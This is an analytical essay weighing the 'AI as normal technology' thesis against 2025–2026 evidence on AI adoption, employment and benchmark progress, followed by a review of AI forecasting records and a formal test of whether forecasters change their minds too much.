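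The best-known argument that AI adoption will take decades is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to describe even major technologies such as electricity and the internet. They reject the idea that AI is something like a new species that will remake society by itself. Five months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) admitted that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title.

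### Four stages

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between the invention of better models, the development of products, and what users do afterwards. The table follows the version of this distinction in Narayanan (2026), *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk at a machine learning conference in Seoul.

| Stage | Example from programming | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | More capable language models | Ideas, experiments and computing power |
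| Product development | Coding agents | Making the product reliable enough for real use |
| Early adoption | Programmers learn to direct agents | Habits and the time it takes to learn |
| Adaptation | Perhaps each team has its own software instead of buying it | Reorganising companies, retraining staff and changing laws |

Narayanan thinks the last stage takes decades and that it had hardly begun in July 2026, even in programming. He also thinks current models are already good enough to transform the economy eventually, even if they never improve.

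One of several reasons the essay gives for expecting slow progress after invention is that mistakes in important work can do serious harm and are hard to foresee. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a signal that can't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the infection.

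AI also learns more slowly outside the laboratory. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because every round of practice on real roads had to be safe. In many organisations, much of what people know is not written down, so AI may have to learn it separately in each one.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will continue to spread slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences, and that more and more jobs will consist of telling AI what to do and checking that it does it. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They give no probabilities. According to their guide, when the *AI 2027* team asked them what 2027 would look like, they answered that it would look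 much like 2025.

The guide also says that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change readers' minds about the thesis. This advice is consistent with the thesis, which is about what happens after a model comes out, but it means that only evidence about use can count for or against the thesis.

### How many people use AI

Surveys of AI use produce very different figures. The table's figure for businesses comes from the US Census Bureau, as reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The other figures come from the polling company Gallup. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) covers employees in general, and *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) covers schools. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a two-year study that Gallup carried out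 with two organisations concerned with jobs.

| Survey | Who | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, reported December 2026 | US businesses | The business used AI in the past two weeks | 25% |
| Kemp, third quarter of 2026 | US employees | At work, at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Chalfant, October 2026 | US employees | At least once a week | 28% |
| Kemp, third quarter of 2026 | US employees | At work, every day | 16% |
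| Brenan, October 2026 | US schoolteachers and other educators | Any AI tool in the past year | 59% |

Estimates of how many employees use AI vary mostly because they differ in how often someone must use it to count as a user. Most American employees use AI at work, but five in six do not use it daily, so enthusiasts and sceptics can both cite accurate figures.

Adoption rates for businesses and employees also differ because the Census Bureau counts a five-person plumbing firm and a supermarket chain as one business each. Suppose an economy has 90 firms with five staff each and ten firms with 500 each. If all the large firms and 15 of the small ones use AI, only 25% of businesses use it, but 93% of employees work for one that does. Adoption also varies by industry, with more than 60% of computing and publishing firms using AI. Employees may also use chatbots without their managers' knowledge.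 Surveys that mostly reach large companies give much higher figures, which probably explains why Senator reported that 78% of organisations used AI.

More than a billion people worldwide use AI, but that figure doesn't show how much they use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, according to a study that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. The study estimated that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made each of those hours about a quarter more productive.

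The same study found that generative AI had spread faster than personal computers, which only 20% of people had adopted after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that computers were expensive, whereas anyone can try a chatbot for free. They also criticize a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. A year later it apparently had only 200 million, so the early growth mostly reflected curiosity. Giving people access to a model also doesn't mean they will use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day.

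It also matters what people use AI for. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors use AI, but that includes transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% said in 2024 that they used a chatbot to help with diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Kemp found that frequent users at work spend less time searching and writing than before, while most report no change in how much they collaborate or how much mental effort they put in. People seem to be doing their old jobs a little faster more than reorganising their work. The historian Lee Vinsel goes further in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), calling the adoption of generative AI so normal that it is boring.

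These surveys cannot show how much good AI does. Of the educators who used AI, 64% (about 38% of all educators) told Gallup that it left them more time for the work they consider most important, but Gallup did not ask whether their pupils learned more. Employees who use AI report gains in speed and creativity, but Jones (2026) notes in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* that they were also more likely to have good jobs already, so if they are happier at work than other people, their jobs may be the reason.

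### Good scores and unsuccessful users

A randomised trial avoids this problem because chance decides who gets AI. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people eight weeks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. Most were undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. They had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other half could use the internet but not AI.

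The leading models already outscored experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory problem-solving. Yet only four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. So few people succeeded that the result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

Partial progress is more informative. Of the people with AI, 69% grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of those without, though this difference could have been due to chance. The AI group had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped, but far less than the models' test scores would suggest.

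Participants in both groups said YouTube was their most useful resource. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

A model's score measures only one of the four steps needed to complete a task with its help. The user has to ask the right question, the model has to answer it correctly, the user has to recognise a good answer, and someone has to carry it out. Suppose a beginner has a 70% chance of asking the right question, an 80% chance of recognising a good answer and a 30% chance of carrying out the procedure properly. If the model answers 80% of questions correctly, the beginner succeeds 13% of the time. Raising the model's score to 95% raises the beginner's success rate only to 16%. In the trial, models often gave people wrong genetic sequences and materials for one of the harder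 tasks, and a beginner could not easily spot these errors.

The test may also have little in common with the job. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of test takers on the American bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the exam mostly tests legal knowledge, which language models are good at recalling. Preparing a legal filing is much harder to turn into a test because it takes judgement, and two good lawyers may disagree about how to do it.

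The trial used models that are more than a year old, so it is weak evidence about what a beginner could do with AI today. Getting a result also takes far fewer steps when AI does the work itself. A coding agent does not need a beginner to understand its answer and carry it out by hand, which may be one reason AI changed programming before it changed laboratory work.

### Hinton's radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Ten years later, Narayanan said in his talk that radiology employment had grown and radiologists were enthusiastically adopting AI.

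Narayanan's recollection that Hinton predicted radiologists would be "basically extinct in five years" is a bit unfair. Hinton made a forecast about a task, reading scans, and drew a conclusion about a job from it. In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

The forecast about the task has held up better than the conclusion. In MASAI, a randomised trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden with more than 100,000 women, AI first rated how suspicious each mammogram looked. One radiologist then read most of them, and two read the most suspicious. In the ordinary procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. Screening with AI required 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, according to results published in The Lancet Digital Health in 2025. But a person still read every mammogram, and mammograms are only one of many kinds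 of scan that radiologists work with.

The number of people in a job can grow even as AI takes over part of the work. Suppose radiologists spend a third of their time reading scans, and AI halves that time. Each patient then takes five sixths as long. If hospitals scan 30% more patients, they need about 8% more radiologists, but if they scan only 10% more, they need about 8% fewer. The number of radiologists employed therefore depends on how many more patients hospitals scan, as well as on how well AI reads the scans.

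Narayanan uses bank tellers as another example. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers. But the number of tellers in the United States has since fallen considerably as customers moved to online banking.

His third example is weaker. He said employment of human translators had stayed more or less stable, even though machine translation had been almost as good as people for nearly a decade. But in their 2025 essay, he and Kapoor listed translators among the few occupations that had already seen "substantial job losses". The two statements may rely on different figures or refer to different kinds of translator, but translation is still not good evidence that AI does not reduce employment.

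Narayanan also applies the distinction between tasks and jobs to programmers. He divides their work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for the result. AI speeds up writing code, which he says was only about a third of the work. In June 2026 he and Kapoor published an essay titled *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. In September the political communication scholar Dave Karpf similarly described coding tools as a real but bounded change.

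Both views depend on which parts of the work AI compresses, and that has been changing. The company that He and colleagues studied had already handed much of its code review to AI, and review belongs to the part that Narayanan says AI is not compressing. There is good evidence from 2026 that AI hasn't compressed that part, but the claim that it won't is a forecast about future models.

### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

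People who expect rapid change often accept that past technologies spread slowly. But they argue that AI might do much of the work of its own adoption, unlike electric motors, which could not redesign factories. AI could, for example, connect itself to a hospital's records, write new procedures and train the staff. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) thinks the dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, including managing other AIs. To capture knowledge that nobody has written down, he suggests paying people to record themselves working and training the next model on the recordings.

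The table shows why this argument matters more than the speed of AI research. The durations are invented, and in reality the stages overlap.

| Stage | As with past technologies | AI research becomes ten times as fast | AI also speeds up the later stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | 3 years | 0.3 years | 0.3 years |
| Product development | 2 years | 2 years | 0.2 years |
| Early adoption | 5 years | 5 years | 2.5 years |
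| Adaptation | 20 years | 20 years | 5 years |
| Total | 30 years | 27.3 years | 8 years |

If only research becomes faster, AI reaches everyday life less than three years sooner. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the bottom row. Some of the work there cannot go much faster, however capable AI becomes. For example, a trial that measures ten-year survival takes at least ten years. Parliaments and trade unions can also choose not to move faster. But a good deal of adaptation is ordinary office work, such as moving records to a new system, which AI could plausibly do. New companies can also organise around AI from the start, without having to persuade anyone to change.

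Other critics mainly object to the word "normal". *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that AI could spread gradually and still be unlike any earlier technology. The Substack version concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong in doubting that the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, similarly thinks that "normal" is the wrong word if the thesis allows for something like AGI within a few decades. The objection is fair, but using a different word would not affect anyone's forecast.

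AI research is a more serious problem for the thesis, because it needs hardly any adoption by outsiders. An AI company is the first to use its own model, and its employees already know how to use it. It does not need a regulator's permission to let the model write code or run experiments. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, treats AI's ability to improve itself as a central point of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that self-improvement would not remove the obstacles outside the laboratory.

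Their statements about self-improvement have nevertheless become more cautious. In September 2025 they wrote that the field was nowhere close to it, and that their thesis would hold even if it happened. By July 2026, Narayanan was defending the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", with self-improvement as his example, although he still denied that it would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) used *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* to announce STABL, a research organisation that will measure progress towards self-improvement as well as the pace of diffusion. They still expect people and organisations to limit the pace of change more than capabilities do.

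One result supports Kapoor and colleagues' view. They had AI agents do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote. This is decent evidence that AI could not yet replace a research team, though the test covered only two research questions. The result doesn't conflict with METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has sped up, because AI can speed up a team a great deal without replacing it.

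Outside the AI companies, the evidence from 2026 about work mostly fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account. Half of American employees use AI at work a few times a year or more, few use it every day, and most frequent users do not report deeper changes in how they work. But a year and a half of slow change cannot confirm a forecast about decades. Programming also seems to support their account less than they say, because the company in He and colleagues' study had reorganised its code review months before Narayanan said adaptation had not really started.

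The thesis is least convincing about AI's risks. Narayanan and Kapoor write that these, like AI's benefits, arise when people deploy it rather than when they develop it. That is true of a bad diagnostic tool, which harms nobody until a hospital uses it. But a model that can break into computer networks could do damage while its developers are still testing it, even if hospitals and law firms are slow to adopt AI.

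## Forecasting records and when a change of mind is justified

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. Lifland and his colleagues, who used to give later dates, wrote in November 2026 that AI would probably outdo the best human AI researchers in 2027. It is too early to check either forecast. For now, the best test of people's judgement about AI is how accurate their smaller predictions about benchmark scores, revenue and use at work have been. These records also bear on how much a sensible person should have changed their mind as the mood about AI shifted.

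### Who was too slow

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but anyone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

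In August 2025 Todd joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute uses to collect forecasts about AI. The table lists some of his own forecasts and some he attributes to others.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
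| Longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Some of these misses are much worse than others. Three months before the forecast date, the best FrontierMath score was already almost three times Todd's forecast, and he had been more bullish than most. But the figure of 5.7% of work tasks was only 1.7 percentage points above the usual forecast and was within Todd's range. His revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

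Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. They deserve some credit, since one could easily have expected AI that can do research mathematics to be upending the job market already. But the forecast was fairly safe, because a new technology rarely changes GDP or employment much within 18 months. Getting it right took less skill than predicting a benchmark score to within a few points.

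Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also failed to appreciate that benchmark progress is often proportional at first, so going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every six months gives a forecast of 10% after another year and a half, while continued doubling gives 32%.

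Superforecasters also did poorly on questions about language models in a 2022 tournament on long-term risks, which had 169 participants, some superforecasters and some subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups underestimated language models' scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that superforecasters did so more. One likely reason is that superforecasters built their reputations by forecasting elections and wars, where a prediction of little change is usually right.

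Experts could be badly wrong too. The median expert on LEAP expected a best score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports. That was about five years early. (Todd's figure for the same period is higher, perhaps because the benchmark's questions keep changing.)

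### Predictions people chose to publicise

A reader who followed public predictions instead of panels would conclude the opposite. *2025 in AI predictions* is a yearly collection of forecasts from blogs, interviews and social media. Most of its forecasts about 2025 overestimated AI. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year, and an OpenAI enthusiast gave a 60% chance that one of the company's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. But Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no single system would manage more than four tasks on a list of hard ones.

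The collection's compiler points out that striking predictions about next year are subject to a selection effect, because the people who make them mostly expect AI to be impressive. Everyone on a panel answers the same questions, including those who expect little to happen. So most people can be too cautious about AI while most predictions in the newspapers are too bold.

The success rate of a small set of forecasts depends heavily on each verdict. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September and counted one as correct, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its four misses include Altman's remark that the first agents might join the workforce in 2025. Someone who thinks the coding agents of November 2025 met this description would count two hits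 out of five, raising the success rate from 20% to 40%.

Todd's rule about company leaders works for only some of these predictions. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That didn't happen, but by July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude wrote 80% of the code the company merged. The forecast was therefore nearly right for Amodei's own company, about a year late, while Musk's was much further off.

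### Close on benchmarks, wrong about revenue

Epoch AI scored a survey in which 421 people forecast AI's progress over 2025. Their median forecasts were much better than one would expect from Todd's account.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Value shown to forecasters | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
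| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or advancing technology the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath row is striking because Todd missed so badly on the same benchmark. These people forecast 40% for the end of 2025. Todd, answering in August 2025, forecast only 32% for a year after that. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) gives the survey dates as 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Some respondents had help, because OpenAI announced o3 midway through the survey and raised the best score from 2% to 24%, but Todd had this information too. The claim that "almost everyone" underestimated AI is therefore true only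 if one leaves out people like these.

The forecasters were an unusual group. Most came through an AI newsletter and its X account, and half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Those who expected this by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than the rest. Forecasting next year's benchmarks accurately is therefore weak evidence that someone is right about AGI.

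Their forecasts were less accurate outside the benchmarks. They expected about half the revenue that the companies earned and three times as much public concern as there was. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave an August 2024 figure as the starting point instead of the December figure of about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the December figure gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold.

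Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. A common scoring method squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. These forecasts score 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average of 0.26 is slightly worse than the 0.25 someone would have scored by answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters by, and they had to predict what OpenAI would publish as well as what its models could do. But these results don't suggest that skill at forecasting benchmarks carried over to forecasting risks.

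Epoch AI suggests that forecasters predict benchmark results more accurately than other outcomes because they have more past data to extrapolate. That is plausible, and it is a reason to place less trust in forecasts of transformative AI, which has no past cases.

### Mathematics and the receding date

In December 2024, a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences produced a median estimate that AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054 (Todd). In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new ideas. Eric Schmidt was one of the few who predicted it, in July 2025,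 and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

A year earlier, respondents to the same survey had put this milestone 27 years away, around 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. The expected date therefore moved about four years later over a year in which OpenAI released the first reasoning model. Different people answered each time, which could explain a shift of a few years in either direction. But in both rounds, respondents put the milestone a little under 30 years away.

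Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the survey's first two rounds, in 2016 and 2022. The 352 researchers surveyed in 2016 did very well. By his count in 2023, they had been too early about six milestones, too late about six, and exactly right about two, winning at poker (2019) and writing a high school history essay (2023). The researchers surveyed in 2022 answered the same questions and were too late about all nine of the milestones that AI had reached. They expected AI to become good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although it had reached that level in 2019. Three months after the survey, ChatGPT reached five milestones that they had placed four to ten years away.

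Alexander thinks many respondents picked a number of years that sounded reasonable rather than working out a date. A hard but feasible task sounds about six years away whether someone asks in 2016 or 2022. Between those two years, the typical expected date moved three years later. If he is right, the 2016 forecasts were accurate partly by luck, because AI happened to take about as long as people's habitual guess.

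Small changes in a question's wording can shift forecasts by decades, which supports his view. In 2016 researchers gave a median date of 2061 for machines doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 for machines doing every *occupation*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the gap between two similar questions was still 69 years in the 2023 round. People with a worked-out view of when AI will replace human labour would not give such different answers.

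Members of the LEAP panel, who regularly answer questions about AI, came closer on mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. This milestone is easier than the one in the researcher survey because substantial help also counts. A quarter of the experts gave 81% or more and a quarter gave 30% or less, so the median alone hides how widely they disagreed.

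### Grading a scenario

The AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027* by comparing how far each number in the scenario, such as a benchmark score or a company's revenue, had actually moved with how far it was predicted to move. A pace of 100% means exactly on schedule. The group's first estimate, in February 2026, was about 65%, and by August it had settled on 70 to 90%. At that pace, an event predicted for 24 months after publication would happen after 27 to 34 months. That is a very good record so far for a scenario that many people dismissed as science fiction.

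The exact figure depends on choices that Lifland and Kokotajlo had to make when grading their own predictions. In February, averaging over categories of prediction gave between 58% and 66%, but averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. METR's time horizons were growing at 104% of the pace in a central run of the group's model, but at 66% of the pace on the group's original published graph, which contained an error. The speedup of AI research was behind schedule largely because the group had since lowered its estimate of the initial speedup. In February they chose the method that made them look worse, which is some reason to trust them. In August they dropped some of the older predictions from the calculation, so faster progress explains only part of the rise from 65%.

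The scenario's financial forecasts matched events unevenly. OpenAI's valuation took six months to reach $500 billion, rather than the two months forecast. But the scenario gave the leading company annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, whereas Anthropic was earning about $65 billion (Todd).

The scenario's most important claims are about what happens after AI takes over AI research. Nearly everything the group has graded comes before that point, and a forecaster could get most of it right by extrapolating existing trends.

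### Ranges that were too narrow

A forecaster can be overconfident without being too optimistic or too pessimistic. In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. He asked for 90% confidence intervals, ranges that each reader thought had a 90% chance of containing the true answer, and analysed the responses before anyone could know who was right (Carlini, 2025).

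On one question, about how well AI would do in programming contests, readers' 90% ranges were so narrow and scattered that any result would fall outside at least half of them. If the same were true of all 30 questions, the average reader would miss at least 15, while a well-calibrated reader should miss about three.

Some of Carlini's readers were 90% sure that the most valuable AI companies would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. OpenAI reached the top of that range in October 2025. Other readers gave ranges for unemployment that left out 4%, which was close to the rate at the time. Carlini found the same overconfidence in people who expected AGI soon and in people who thought AI was a fad. His readers are not a random sample, and many presumably answered in a hurry, but haste can hardly explain all the narrow ranges, since a wide range takes no longer to type.

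### How much a good record proves

The forecasts in Todd's table are closer to one test than to five separate ones, because benchmark scores, revenue and use at work all depend partly on how fast models improved. Models improved fast, but if progress had slowed in the spring of 2025, the superforecasters would have looked wise on nearly every row and Todd would have looked gullible. A period of 18 months gives only one such result, and the surveys of 2016 and 2022 show how quickly a group's reputation can change.

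The choice of questions also affects how accurate forecasters appear. About half of the survey that Epoch AI scored was about benchmarks connected with AI research, because it was meant to track the kind of future described in *AI 2027*. The same 421 people might have looked far too optimistic in a survey about robots, hospital waiting times or legal work. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, and his admission that he was too cautious supports his earlier public argument that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. This does not make his figures wrong, and the FrontierMath result in particular is too large to be explained by any choice of presentation.

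Finally, higher benchmark scores don't necessarily bring large economic effects. Forecasters underestimated scores on FrontierMath by a factor of three but correctly expected little effect on GDP. Someone who predicted the scores perfectly and assumed that economic growth would follow would have made a worse economic forecast than the superforecasters did.

### When does a forecast move too much?

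Being wrong is different from changing your mind too often. You may well expect to revise a rational forecast, but you should not know in which direction. If you already know that you will be more pessimistic about AI next month, you have a reason to be more pessimistic today.

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned this principle into a test that works even if nobody knows what the right forecast was. Take an event that will either happen or not, and suppose that a forecaster gives it probability *p* today and *q* tomorrow. The test needs two quantities:

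- Movement is the squared change, (*q* − *p*)².
- Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*). It is greatest, at 0.25, when *p* is 50%, and falls to 0 when the forecaster is sure either way.

Subtract the fall in uncertainty from the movement:

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)]

= *q*² − 2*pq* + *p*² − *p* + *p*² + *q* − *q*²

= (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

Today the forecaster knows *p*, so 2*p* − 1 is a fixed number. Tomorrow's *q* is unknown, but a rational forecaster's *q* averages *p* over everything that might happen. The average of *p* − *q* is therefore zero, and so is the average of the whole expression. The same holds for every later day, and adding the days together shows that expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. On average, then, people who rationally change their minds a lot should also be learning a lot.

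Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin. Before the first toss, an observer puts the chance of two heads at 25%.

| Tosses | Chance of this | Belief in two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25% | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.3125 |
| Tails, then either | 50% | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |

The average movement is 0.1875, which equals the uncertainty at the start, 0.25 × 0.75. Every path's movement is well above or well below that average, even though the person watching never makes a mistake.

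Now take someone whose probability of AGI by some fixed date goes from 40% to 60%, down to 35% and up to 55%.

| Change | Movement | Uncertainty before and after | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | 0.0400 | 0.2400, 0.2400 | 0 |
| 60% to 35% | 0.0625 | 0.2400, 0.2275 | 0.0125 |
| 35% to 55% | 0.0400 | 0.2275, 0.2475 | −0.0200 |
| Total | 0.1425 | 0.2400, 0.2475 | −0.0075 |

This person has moved by 0.1425 and ended up slightly less certain than before. This looks like overreaction, and it almost certainly would be if a hundred forecasters had similar paths on unrelated questions. One path does not prove it, because a rational person can receive three pieces of strong news that point in different directions. To justify the first step, the news must be 2.25 times as likely if AGI is coming by that date as if it is not. The second step needs news about 2.8 times as likely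 if AGI is not coming by then, and the third needs news about 2.3 times as likely if it is.

A forecaster's probabilities must move a lot before the movement alone rules out that the forecaster is rational. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for a rational forecaster who starts at 50% and eventually learns the answer, total movement reaches 5 at most one time in twenty. Their numerical work suggests that the real limit is nearer 1.3. The path from 40% to 55% averages about 0.05 per change, so it would take some 28 changes of that size to reach that limit. Too little movement is even harder to detect. Someone who barely changes their mind for years may be stubborn, or may have been waiting for an event that did not happen.

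The test becomes useful with many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 political events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than reduction in uncertainty. The same people tended to move too much on one event after another. Betting prices for sports matches showed almost no excess movement after the researchers removed very short-term changes. One possible cause of excess movement is base-rate neglect, in which people give the latest news too much weight compared with what they already knew, as people who comment on AI often seem to do.

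The test does not work on dates. Augenblick and Rabin show that if a person reports only an expected value, such as a year, any pattern of jumps could be rational, because nobody can tell whether a jump is large without knowing the range of possibilities. Most AI forecasters publish a median date, which can also drift later simply because time passes without AGI. The test therefore can't show whether Kokotajlo's move from 2027 to 2030 and most of the way back was rational. If forecasters also published a probability, such as that of AGI by the end of 2030, and updated it every month, in a few years anyone could check whether they had been responding to evidence or to the general mood.

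### Changes of mind in 2025 and 2026

Without such a series, we can still check whether the news behind each change was strong enough to justify it. Most of the public disappointment after GPT-5 fails this test. Suppose someone thought AGI by 2030 was 50% likely and cut that to 30% after the launch. That cut makes sense only if the launch was about 2.3 times as likely in a world where AGI arrives after 2030 as in one where it arrives by then. But GPT-5 was on the existing trend, and a company can release an on-trend model with a fault in it whether AGI is four years away or forty. If the launch was 1.2 times as likely in the slower world, which seems generous, the estimate should have fallen to about 45%.

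There was better evidence for caution that year. METR's randomised trial found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, and reasoning models had not become as dependable at everyday tasks as companies had hoped. Forecasters who pushed their dates back by a couple of years for these reasons were responding to news about AI. Some of that news turned out to be misleading, and Wiblin withdrew his argument about the cost of thinking time, but a change of mind can be justified at the time even if it looks wrong a year later.

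The enthusiasm for coding agents that December also followed a product launch, but that launch was a better reason to update than GPT-5's. Sceptics had said that agents could not finish substantial work alone, and then programmers watched Claude Opus 4.5 do it. A single product can be strong evidence if it does what sceptics had said AI could not do. AI's results in mathematics were similarly strong evidence for Todd because they removed his reason for expecting a long wait, but they are weaker evidence for someone who doubted that AI could run a café.

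The AI Futures Project based its April and November 2026 revisions on measurements, which are a better reason to change a forecast than a product launch. But the two revisions are not independent, because METR produced much of the evidence for both. A forecaster who updates fully on METR's assessment of Anthropic, and then again on every commentary about it, counts the same evidence more than once.

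People seem to be especially bad at telling strong news from weak. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people reacted too much to weak signals and too little to strong ones, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. Nobody has tested this on forecasts of AI, but the events of 2025 fit it well. One awkward launch persuaded many people that progress was over, while most forecasters expected too little progress despite a trend measured over several years.

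If a group's forecasts keep missing in the same direction, its members can predict their next revision and should make it now. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores in 2022 and again in 2025, so those who had guessed too low both times had good reason to raise their estimates further than felt natural. Todd thinks he had done this by the end of 2025. But this reasoning applies only to the kind of question they had got wrong. Underestimating benchmark scores was not a reason to expect faster GDP growth, and the people who forecast 88% on SWE-bench Verified had been too high.

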